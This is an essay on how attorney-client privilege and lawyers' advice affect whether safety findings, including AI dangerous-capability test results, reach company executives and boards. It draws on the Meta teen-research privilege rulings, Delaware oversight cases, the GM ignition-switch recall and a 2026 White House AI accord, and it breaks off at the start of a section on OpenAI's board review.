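An AI developer's pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities are more like the audits and simulated attacks that companies commission to find weaknesses than like investigations after a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues found milder effects in these audits and simulated attacks than in breach investigations. Most lawyers doubted that privilege would cover such work, and most interviewees doubted that companies skip it for fear of creating evidence, because the security benefit is too large.

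Some lawyers still interfered with the results. One received an assessment so bad that the testers were told to leave it in draft. Another said lawyers often toned assessments down and never passed particularly negative ones on to the client. When that happens, the people responsible for the system may never learn how bad the results were. An AI developer runs many of its own tests, so its engineers would normally see the raw results whatever a lawyer did to the report. The heavier restrictions seem more likely after someone has been hurt, or when the company discovers it has told the public or a regulator something false.

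No one appears to have repeated the study since 2023 or run a similar one among AI developers. More recent material is mostly advice from law firms, which suggests that the habits persist. In 2025 Greenberg Traurig told companies to assume that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic firm, and to save substantive updates for phone calls where possible. No one has measured how much harm these habits do. Woods and colleagues report what interviewees thought about the effect on security but draw no causal conclusion, partly because people are reluctant to blame their own profession. They suggest testing whether lawyers' strategies change how long a company takes to contain an attack. There is fairly strong evidence that lawyers reduce what gets written down, but the claim that this makes systems less safe rests mostly on the opinions of investigators, who have an interest in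 writing more reports.

### Do people speak more freely under privilege?

The Supreme Court assumed in *Upjohn* that people tell lawyers more in confidence. If they do, that could make up for a poorer written record, but the evidence is weak. In the NACDL survey, 95 per cent of respondents expected clients to be less candid without privilege, and 90 per cent said privilege made employees more likely to come forward or agree to an interview. However, the association received replies from 365 of the 12,000 members it emailed, and it was campaigning to defend privilege at the time. While 88 per cent of respondents thought senior employees knew of the privilege or relied on it, only 62 per cent thought so of middle and lower ranks, where most engineers and testers work.

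Clients are less convinced than lawyers that privilege encourages disclosure. Leong, in *Attorney-Client Privilege in the Public Sector*, reviews a 1962 Yale study in which 72 per cent of lawyers believed it did, but only about half of laypeople said they would be less open without it. In a survey from the late 1980s, nearly 30 per cent of people who had consulted a lawyer said they had revealed something they would have withheld without a guarantee of confidentiality. That is a real effect, but those people were talking to their own lawyers, not to their employer's. In the only empirical study of corporate privilege that Leong found, also from the 1980s, executives said privilege was a factor in confiding in counsel, but not a decisive one.

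Leong also interviewed 25 government lawyers in 2005 and 2006, when courts disagreed about whether their clients had any privilege at all. Most said they could still represent their clients effectively and that the clients were not preoccupied with the risk of disclosure. But government officials are used to public scrutiny and may mind it less than a company's staff would. All these studies rely on what people say about their behaviour, and none compares what employees told lawyers with and without protection.

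Privilege probably makes some people speak more freely, particularly senior people who expect the company to share their interest in secrecy. A similar argument applies to written work. One breach lawyer said companies need candour to improve their security, but that a frank assessment becomes "a roadmap for plaintiffs". This is why Schwarcz and colleagues would protect breach reports whether or not a lawyer is involved, and require companies to disclose specific evidence in return.

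The candour argument supports keeping an interview confidential, but it is a much weaker reason for writing no technical report or keeping the results from engineers. In the weapons-test case, the company could keep what the script's author told counsel confidential and still give its engineers a written account of how the script miscounted.

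## When does legal advice about safety research lose its protection?

The lawyers in the breach study mostly limited what investigators wrote about events that had already happened. Lawyers can also advise on research still under way, for example by suggesting that researchers reword a finding, leave out a figure or drop a study. That advice is normally protected like any other legal advice. It loses its protection if the client used it to further a crime or fraud, and it was never protected if it was really business advice. Since October 2025, judges in Washington and California have reached different conclusions when applying these rules to four documents in which researchers at Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, described lawyers' advice about research on teenagers.

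### The crime-fraud exception

Privilege exists partly to give lawyers a chance to talk clients out of breaking the law, so there is no reason to keep a conversation secret when the client wants help breaking it. Judge Yvonne Williams restated the local test for this exception in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the first of the Meta rulings. The party seeking the documents must show that the client consulted a lawyer to get help with a crime or fraud, and that the lawyer's advice or services were misused. Because the test depends on the client's intentions, even an honest lawyer's advice can lose its protection.

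Courts differ on how strong the evidence must be. District of Columbia courts require probable cause, meaning enough evidence to persuade a reasonable and prudent person that the communication furthered the wrongdoing. The Ninth Circuit requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the wrongdoing is more likely than not, according to the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the business federation filed in support of Meta. The District's exception also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system".

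The party trying to prove all this usually can't see the documents, so a judge can read them privately, which lawyers call in camera review. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Zolin* (1989) that to get this review, the party needs only enough facts to support a reasonable, good-faith belief that the documents may reveal evidence of the crime or fraud. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted that standard in the *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge* and agreed to read documents.

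A judge who agrees to read the documents must still decide whether the other side gets them. The *Kadrey plaintiffs reply to Meta discovery letter* (2025) acknowledges that in the Ninth Circuit, the party claiming privilege must have a chance to present its own evidence before the judge orders disclosure. Some reviews end in disclosure. In October 2025, a federal court in Kansas read 46 documents in a case against the drug company Teva, applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered the release of redacted passages, according to Berman's *Definition and Application the Crime-Fraud Exception to A-C Privilege* (2025).

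Timing matters too. In *Kadrey*, Magistrate Judge Hixson (2025) refused to apply the exception to a document created after the alleged crime was complete, because the plaintiffs cited no authority for doing so. In the invented case of the misreported weapons test, the company could therefore ask its lawyers what it owed for reporting 22 completions and expect that conversation to stay private. It would run a much greater risk of losing that protection if it knew the figure was false and asked them how to keep customers believing it.

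### The four Meta documents

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over documents that included four in which researchers discussed advice from company lawyers. The District pointed out the four documents to Meta between March and August 2025, and Meta took them back, claiming privilege.

The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023. By then, Meta was a defendant in a multidistrict litigation over harm to young users, in which one judge in California handles a large group of related federal lawsuits together. Williams read the documents privately and described them. In the first two, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers'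 mental health. The fourth was about advice on a presentation that would tell executives how much harmful content teenagers saw.

The District gave three reasons why Meta should return the documents. One was that Meta had described them too vaguely in its privilege log, the list of withheld documents that a party must provide. Williams agreed that the log was inadequate, but she had read the documents, and both sides accepted that they generally contained privileged communications. She therefore did not think Meta had forfeited its claim, and she assumed that the documents were privileged.

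The District also argued that Meta had waived privilege, because a senior executive had publicly denied in 2021 that the company buried research it disliked, and because the researchers had given testimony that the District said contradicted their own messages. Williams rejected this argument because neither the executive nor the researchers had revealed any specific legal advice. A company can therefore make broad public claims about its research without giving up privilege over what its lawyers said about it.

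Only the crime-fraud argument succeeded. Williams noted that, while lawsuits were pending, the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research specifically to reduce Meta's potential liability. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its liability, and on 23 October 2025 she gave the company seven days to produce the documents. She added in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so.

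Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that no research findings had been deleted or destroyed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). The order leaves room for that defence, because Williams named no particular crime and did not find that anyone had destroyed research. Lawyers for any company facing lawsuits also try to limit its liability. Her case is strongest on the first two documents, where, as she read them, evidence of what Meta knew was to be removed because investigators might use it.

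On 5 January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the documents (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that she would not consider sworn statements from the employees involved, and that she gave a new reason for her decision, namely that the documents were direct evidence of the consumer fraud the District alleged.

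### The California courts refuse

A week later, a federal court in California reached the opposite result on the same documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the reasoning from a ruling dated 5 June, though the Chamber had already quoted some of the same wording from the January order. The court agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence could fall within the exception, but it found no such advice here.

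According to the court, the first two documents were about possible changes to the proposal for a study called MYST. One employee had written that the wording "ultimately" did not change. Meta had already produced seven versions of the study and still had earlier drafts of the proposal. The third document showed lawyers discussing a redesign of the study but not telling anyone to alter evidence. The lawyers' suggestions in the fourth document led to changes in a slide deck, but Meta had kept the earlier slides.

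The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could compare them with the later ones, but let the company keep the lawyers' advice private. If the earlier versions did not exist, the plaintiffs could ask again. State attorneys general tried again over a disputed slide deck. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang rejected their request on 18 May but ordered Meta to produce the original version, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

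On 15 January, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees similar lawsuits in the California state courts, also refused to apply the exception. In her ruling, which the Chamber quotes, she held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The plaintiffs could tell a jury that Meta had changed or withheld research, but could not see any legal advice behind the decision.

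### The appeal in Washington

Meta asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders. The Chamber and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, filed a brief supporting Meta on 26 January. They argued that almost any advice about legal risk could make a company's liability harder to prove, so a rule against "obfuscating" liability would cover much of what company lawyers do. Their example was a lawyer who notices that a draft presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. They also said that Williams had not explained how the advice furthered the alleged deception of consumers, so her second reason would put privilege at risk whenever an opponent alleged fraud.

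These are serious objections to how Williams wrote her orders, and lawyers need to be able to correct a careless phrase. But the brief's examples are mostly about wording. Advice to remove a finding or block a study is harder to defend as a correction, because it makes the account of the product less complete rather than more accurate.

In July 2026, the appeals court denied Meta's request for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a trial judge before the case is over. The court said it could grant the writ only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud, as quoted in MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). It therefore decided only that Williams could reach that conclusion, without deciding whether it was correct. The orders stand, but it remains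 unsettled whether obscuring liability is enough to trigger the exception in the District.

### The August 2026 trial

In August a group of states took Meta to trial in the federal litigation, claiming it had misled the public about the risks to teenagers. They wanted to call Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta argued that this testimony would reveal privileged advice.

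Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to bar the testimony outright. On 21 August she said she would consider each communication separately, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). Legal advice would stay private, but she would not protect what a lawyer had said "with a business hat on". She regarded lawyers' comments on ongoing research as business advice. She protected one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also questioned whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

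Gonzalez Rogers also explained what a witness could say when the advice itself was privileged. If a lawyer tells a researcher to change a report and the company publishes a revised version, the researcher may not be able to repeat the lawyer's instruction, but he can still testify about what the original contained, unless that was itself legal advice. David Levine, a law professor interviewed by the Daily Journal, thought this approach would help keep the dispute out of the appeals court.

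On 25 August Gonzalez Rogers overruled the magistrate judge and removed the redactions from an Instagram team's chat of 7 July 2023. The chat's date and subject suggest that it was the fourth disputed document. She held that Meta had redacted business advice rather than legal advice, according to MLex (2026), so she did not need to rely on the crime-fraud exception.

The team had been preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and another executive. Lawyers removed figures such as one showing that teenagers saw eating-disorder content at two and a half times the adult rate. They also changed a statement that teens and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it. One employee guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail showing that executives had seen the information. She also pasted in an in-house lawyer's instruction to get the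 deck "buttoned up" so that it created no "litigation exposure risk" for them.

Mosseri testified that this was "all news to me" and that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. He thought the purpose of legal review was to give executives the best possible information. Francesco Fogu, the design director whose team made the slides, said he was surprised because nobody had told him before to "hide data from leadership", according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. But Fogu also said that he was allowed to give executives the figures orally and that the figures remained in reports linked from the slides. He said the presentation led to Instagram's teen accounts, a set of protections Meta launched in 2024.

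If Fogu is right, the finding reached management despite the edits and led to a safety improvement. That would fit Meta's statement that nobody had deleted any research. However, Fogu still works for Meta, and a spoken figure leaves no record to check. An executive would also have had to open the linked reports to find a number the team had originally put in front of him.

The next day, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 29 states, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*. The settlement ended the trial without a verdict and made an appeal against the judge's decision on the chat unlikely.

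The dispute continued in the lawsuits by injured users and school districts, where Gonzalez Rogers ordered Meta in September to review its privilege claims over 300 documents again. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv" (Atkins, 2026, *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). In October, after the judge refused to let Meta use an AI tool to recheck 170,000 documents, the company agreed to let an independent special master recheck potentially thousands of withheld documents (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*). In November the plaintiffs asked for sanctions, alleging that Meta had wrongly withheld tens of thousands of documents (Clough, 2026, *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told*).

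### Why the courts disagreed

| Judge | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, D.C. Superior Court | Is there probable cause that Meta used the advice to obscure its liability? | Yes: Meta must produce all four documents |
| Magistrate judge, federal court in California | Did lawyers advise destroying or irreversibly altering evidence? | No: the advice stays private, but Meta must produce earlier drafts |
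| Kuhl, California state court | Did Meta destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation? | No: the advice stays private |
| Gonzalez Rogers, federal court in California | Was the advice in the July 2023 chat legal advice? | No: Meta must disclose it |

The federal magistrate judge attributed the difference from Williams partly to the law. The District's lower standard of proof and its broad category of "other misconduct" do make the exception easier to apply there. The evidence also differed. Williams relied on the documents and their dates, while the magistrate judge also considered sworn statements from employees and asked both sides how Meta had used the advice.

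But the judges also disagreed about what would count as wrongdoing. Williams found the apparent aim of obscuring liability sufficient. The two California judges who considered the exception looked at whether the evidence had survived. So Meta could lose in Washington and win in California even if every judge accepted that lawyers had asked for changes and that the company had kept the earlier drafts.

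Gonzalez Rogers's ruling doesn't contradict Williams's, because Williams only assumed the documents were privileged. The business-advice approach is less drastic, since a judge can order disclosure without accusing anyone of misconduct. But its reach is uncertain because it depends on the Ninth Circuit's primary-purpose test. Under *Kellogg*'s broader test, a significant legal purpose might have protected the same chat.

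Asking whether the evidence survived is useful in a lawsuit, where the plaintiffs can obtain earlier drafts and show a jury what changed. The question is less useful to an executive who sees only the final slides, and even less useful when lawyers have discouraged the research itself. Comparing two versions of a study plan can show which questions a company dropped, but it can't show what the research would have found.

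The misreported weapons test would raise the same difficulty. Suppose the company's lawyers told staff to leave the corrected score of 62 out of the directors' slides. Under the approach of the two California judges who refused to apply the exception, the customer could obtain the test log and the earlier slides, but not the lawyers' advice. Gonzalez Rogers might order the company to disclose the advice as well. If the lawyers instead persuaded the company not to check whether the faulty script had also misjudged earlier models, the customer could find out that nobody had checked, but no court could order the company to produce corrected scores, because none would exist.

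## Must the findings reach the board?

Meta fought to keep its lawyers' comments on the Instagram slides from outsiders. Privilege was no reason to keep the figures from its own executives, because a company can show its lawyers' work to the people who run it without losing protection. Directors have an even stronger claim to see such material. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a director can normally demand any legal advice the board received. But directors are unlikely to demand a test result they have never heard of, and the rules requiring others to report it to them are much weaker.

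### What a director can demand

In early 2013 most of the directors of Morgans Hotel Group were planning a deal with a fellow director's investment firm. They kept it from Jason Kalisman, a director with ties to the company's largest shareholder, and a company lawyer told him that no deal was under consideration. Days later he received eleven documents, three of them more than 80 pages long, and notice of a meeting the next day to approve the deal. He was the only director who did not vote for it. He sued, and when he asked for the lawyers' files, the company claimed privilege against him.

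In *Kalisman v. Friedman*, Laster (2013), a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, rejected a company's claim that it could withhold privileged legal advice from Kalisman, one of its directors. Laster reasoned that directors share responsibility for the company, so they are joint clients of its lawyers and cannot assert privilege against one another. A majority of the board cannot choose which directors hear the advice, and a law firm cannot withhold work product from its own client. The company feared that Kalisman would misuse what he learned, but Laster would not deny him access on a suspicion.

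Laster recognised three limits on a director's access to the company's legal advice. A director can agree in advance to see less. The company can withhold advice from a director who has become its opponent and can no longer reasonably think that its lawyers act for him. The board can openly set up a committee that excludes a director, and the committee can keep its own lawyers' advice private, at least while it works. Because the Morgans directors had hidden their plans, Laster let them withhold advice only from the day they openly voted to leave Kalisman out.

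The limit for committees matters most for safety findings because boards tend to give serious investigations to a committee, as OpenAI's did after Sam Altman's dismissal. Laster left open how often the committee must update the other directors and whether it can keep its files from them afterward. In the invented case of the misreported weapons test, any director could ask for the researcher's memo to the general counsel. But if a committee had taken over the inquiry, a director outside it might have to wait for the committee to decide what to share.

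Directors may have less access to privileged material in other states. Delaware lets former directors see privileged material from their time on the board, which the law firm Weil describes as the minority position. Most courts seem to treat the company alone as the client. The corporate-law blog post *Kalisman v. Friedman - A California Analysis* (2013) expresses doubt that a California court would follow Laster's reasoning.

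### Why lawyers brief fewer people

Lawyers also have a reason to keep findings from directors who are entitled to them. In the Delaware case *Ryan v. Gifford*, a company lost its privilege by presenting an investigation to its own board.

Maxim, a chip maker, had backdated stock options, recording them as granted on earlier days when the share price was lower. Shareholders sued in June 2006, and two days later the board set up a special committee of one director. His lawyers at the firm Orrick and their forensic accountants held 32 interviews and reviewed 270,000 electronic documents. In January 2007 they presented their findings to the board over two days. The audience included directors the shareholders were suing and those directors' personal lawyers. Nobody wrote a report, and no director could leave the room with documents or notes.

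In November 2007 the court ordered Maxim to hand over everything it had withheld as privileged. Chandler (2008) explained the order in *Ryan v. Gifford* when he refused to let Maxim appeal early. The defendants had heard the committee's findings to protect themselves rather than to act for the company, so telling them and their lawyers amounted to telling outsiders. They had then cited the findings in court as proof of their innocence while refusing to let the shareholders see the work behind those findings. Separately, the *Garner* doctrine lets shareholders suing on a company's behalf obtain privileged material if they show good cause, and Chandler found that these shareholders had.

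Laster (2007), then in private practice, wrote that the ruling had "major implications for special committee practice". Lockwood (2007), in *Chancery Rules on Privilege and Corporate Investigations*, warned boards that privilege might not keep an investigation from shareholders. Chandler thought Maxim had overstated the consequences. He said the ruling would not apply if the directors were acting for the company, had not brought their personal lawyers and did not use the findings to clear themselves. It also would not apply to a committee with power to act without the rest of the board.

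So *Ryan* does not penalise a company for informing its directors, but a cautious lawyer can satisfy it most easily by limiting who hears the findings. Law firms still teach it that way, and MoFo's *Attorney-Client Privilege in the Boardroom is Powerful, But Not Invincible*, published in 2026, presents *Ryan* as a lesson in who should be present. The lesson is awkward for a safety finding because the directors with the most to lose may be the ones who approved the release. They are possible defendants, but they also need to know that they relied on a wrong number. A board can deal with this by giving a committee the power to delay or withdraw the product, so that the committee can act on the finding without first presenting it to the full board.

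### The oversight duty

Under *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company, shareholders can hold the directors of a Delaware company personally liable if the directors never tried to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and ignored its warnings. Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) points out that a failed reporting system is not enough, because the directors must have known that they were not doing their jobs.

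For two decades, such oversight claims against directors almost always failed early, but one survived in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and the outbreak was linked to three deaths. Managers had received test reports of listeria in the company's plants, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them, according to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* adds that the board had no procedure requiring managers to pass on safety reports.

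The directors argued that food regulators inspected the plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court rejected this argument because a company can satisfy its regulators while its board monitors nothing. Food safety was critical to an ice cream maker's business, so the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. The court let the directors decide how to do so. It ruled only on whether the lawsuit could continue and did not find anyone liable.

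Two later Chancery rulings extended the idea. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Zurn let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, managers reported on it when they chose to, and the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. In 2023 Vice Chancellor Laster held in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that officers owe an oversight duty too. Officers must look out for warning signs in their own areas and report them upward, but they have to report signs from outside those areas only if they are particularly serious.

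An AI developer's board could hardly argue that the safety of its models is a side issue, so *Marchand* probably requires it to have some way of hearing about dangerous test results. But the managers and lawyers below the board make the most important decision, which is whether a result counts as a warning, and directors can't ignore a warning they never received. If the board in the weapons-test case received a quarterly safety summary that still listed 22 completions instead of 62, the directors would have a working system and no warning to ignore. *McDonald's* narrows this gap, because the head of safety or the general counsel could be liable for withholding the corrected figure. Shareholders would still need to show bad faith, and an officer who honestly thought the error harmless would have a good defence.

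### When lawyers must report upward

Lawyers have their own duties to report bad news to higher levels of the company. States adopt the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13 with changes, and California has its own version. A federal rule, Part 205 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's regulations, covers lawyers who practise before the Commission for listed companies and other companies that file with it.

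| Rule | What triggers it | Who must hear | When the lawyer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Rule 1.13 | The lawyer knows of a breach of duty to the company, or lawbreaking attributable to it, that is likely to injure it substantially | Someone higher up, and the board if the circumstances warrant it | The lawyer reasonably believes that going higher is not necessary in the company's best interest |
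| California Rule 1.13 | The lawyer knows of the conduct, and knows or should know that it is such a violation and likely to injure the company substantially | The same | The same |
| Part 205 | Credible evidence of a material breach of securities law, of fiduciary duty or of similar law | The chief legal officer, then independent directors or the board | The chief legal officer responds appropriately within a reasonable time |

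All three rules depend on a violation of law or duty. A model that could help someone build a weapon may break no law, and in that case none of these rules requires a lawyer who learns of it to tell the directors. The two professional rules also depend on the injury the company would suffer, so danger to the public counts only to the extent that it would harm the company.

The misreported test is an easier case because it involves a false statement. If the company had given customers or investors the figure of 22 and kept using it after learning the truth, its lawyers would have good grounds to think the company was breaking the law. If the company had quietly corrected the figure, the lawyers could reasonably conclude that there was nothing left to report.

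The rules are weakest for lawyers whom the company hires to investigate. Under Part 205, a lawyer whom the chief legal officer assigns to examine possible wrongdoing doesn't have to report to the board herself, as long as she reports back to that officer. The officer must then inform the board or one of its committees, unless both lawyers reasonably believe that there was no material violation. In that case, Part 205 doesn't require either of them to tell the board, however alarming the technical findings are.

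If the board hears of a clear violation and does nothing, Model Rule 1.13 allows a lawyer to disclose information outside the company in limited circumstances, but this permission does not cover what she learned while investigating an alleged violation for the company. California's version of the rule does not allow outside disclosure at all. A lawyer there can urge the board to reconsider and, if that fails, resign.

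Enforcement is also limited, because only the Commission can enforce Part 205 and shareholders cannot sue under it. A privately held AI developer is often outside its scope.

### What General Motors' lawyers knew

In early 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The board hired Anton Valukas of the law firm Jenner & Block to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade, and his report to the directors became public that June.

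GM's in-house lawyers had been settling claims over crashes in which the airbags had not inflated. From 2010, according to Valukas, outside lawyers warned them more than once that a jury might award punitive damages. In July 2011 the in-house lawyers met engineers, who opened an investigation that made little progress. In April 2013 a lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt, confronted GM's switch engineer with evidence that the switch had been changed without a new part number. Outside counsel warned GM again in July, and GM settled the case in September. Managers decided on a recall at the end of January 2014. The general counsel, Michael Millikin, and the board first heard of the problem in February.

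Valukas found no plot to keep the directors ignorant. For years engineers had classed stalling as a customer inconvenience, not a safety defect, and the lawyers believed the engineers were dealing with the problem. Only settlements above a set amount needed Millikin's approval, so his staff could settle a case over a fatal crash without him. Some employees told Valukas they took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the lawyers disapproved, though nobody could name a lawyer who had told them not to.

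The upward-reporting rules would have helped little. Federal law requires a carmaker to notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a car has a safety defect, but GM's engineers had not formally made that determination. A lawyer could therefore say that he knew of crashes and lawsuits but not of a violation. The lawyers had enough information to see that people were dying in cars with a common fault, but rules that depend on knowing about lawbreaking did not require them to report that upward.

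The oversight duty did not help either. Shareholders sued GM's directors, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2015. The judge found no bad faith because the company had a system for reporting risks and the directors had not known about the switch. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision the next year. Since the later *Marchand* decision, a court might ask more pointedly whether the board had a system for safety in particular. But the logic of the GM ruling still stands, and it makes directors safer from liability the lower in the company a finding stops.

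GM's remedy was more practical than any of these rules. Millikin told a Senate committee in July 2014 that he would review every case involving a death or serious injury before it settled or went to trial, paying attention to unresolved engineering questions. Whether he reviews a case depends on what happened to the customer, so no one has to decide first whether the company broke the law. An AI developer could treat test results the same way, for instance by sending the board any score above the threshold in its safety policy and any correction to a score it had already reported. In the weapons-test case, the figure of 62 would then go to the directors automatically.

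GM's case also shows that a board can receive a written report and publish it while keeping some of the investigation privileged. In 2015 a federal judge in New York let GM withhold the notes of Valukas's interviews from people suing the company, even though GM had disclosed his conclusions.

### What the minutes record and who can read them

When lawyers do brief the board, the minutes may be the only lasting record. The law firm MoFo advises companies to note in the minutes who was present and that directors received legal advice on a topic, discussed it and asked questions, but not what the advice was. It would rather nobody recorded the meeting itself. Skadden, another law firm, gives boards similar advice about AI transcription. Minute-takers deliberately leave out many of the directors' comments, but an AI transcript would include them, and the company would probably have to give it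 to an opponent in a lawsuit. In Delaware a lawyer's draft of the minutes is privileged, but a chatbot's draft may not be.

This advice makes sense for legal opinions, but it does more damage when a briefing mixes opinions with facts. An entry stating that counsel advised on "a matter relating to model evaluation" would protect the company's legal position, but a director who joined the board a year later would not learn from it that a model had failed its weapons test. The company can avoid this by having an engineer present the test score separately and recording it in the ordinary minutes, since the score is not privileged.

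Shareholders can also use the minutes, because Section 220 of Delaware's corporate code lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The *Marchand* plaintiff built his case this way, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*. The records he obtained showed no board-level system for food safety.

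Shareholders could once obtain more than the files directors had seen. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the *Garner* doctrine and ordered Walmart to give a pension fund privileged files on its handling of suspected bribery in Mexico. Some came from officers and had never gone to the directors, and these could show what the officers knew and how much they had passed on.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can now usually obtain only a defined set of formal records, including board minutes, materials given to the board in connection with its decisions, and certain financial statements. Their request must describe its purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity. To get more, such as officers' emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential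 to their purpose. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent.

The change protects companies from expensive searches, but it makes a case like GM's harder to uncover. Board minutes can show that directors never discussed a danger, but not that the legal department knew about it, which a shareholder would have to prove to establish that an officer had failed to report upward. Boards now have good reason to put safety on the agenda and to record that they did, but much less reason to record what they heard.

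### The White House Accord

Six companies have since promised to send safety reports to their boards. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text.

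The Accord sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
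- An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer goes beyond *Marchand*, which requires directors only to try to have a system of their own design. The Accord specifies who reports and to whom, and lets outside evaluators reach directors without going through management.

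The Accord is also voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It provides no penalty for a company that ignores it. The signatories accept that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interprets this as declining to support legislation now. The Accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can decide how demanding its audits will be.

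It produced little in the first two months. On 3 December officials met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. At least one company, OpenAI, had acted earlier, announcing an independent Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. Senior managers brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and it can delay a release together with the full board, according to The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns*.

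The Accord could have legal effects that its signatories did not state. Once a committee exists to receive safety reports, its directors will find it harder to claim that they saw no warning, and shareholders can ask for its minutes. If a company publicly promised a committee and then failed to set it up, that would also look bad in an oversight lawsuit.

But the reporting clause covers the people who run and audit the controls and does not mention lawyers. If the general counsel takes over the misreported weapons test, the safety team may assume that the legal department will inform the committee, much as GM's lawyers assumed that the engineers were dealing with the switch. The outside auditor might catch the error by rescoring the original log, if the company gives the auditor access to it. Otherwise, the finding reaches the committee only if someone inside the company chooses to pass it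 on, though California does require large AI developers to give their staff an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns.

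## What did OpenAI's board receive from its outside law firm?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four days later, after investors objected and much of the staff threatened to leave, the company decided to take him back. The directors who left the board as part of that settlement wanted an independent inquiry into his conduct, and a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. WilmerHale briefed the committee on the results. The public got a summary a few paragraphs long, and WilmerHale reportedly never wrote a fuller account.

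### The review and its published summary

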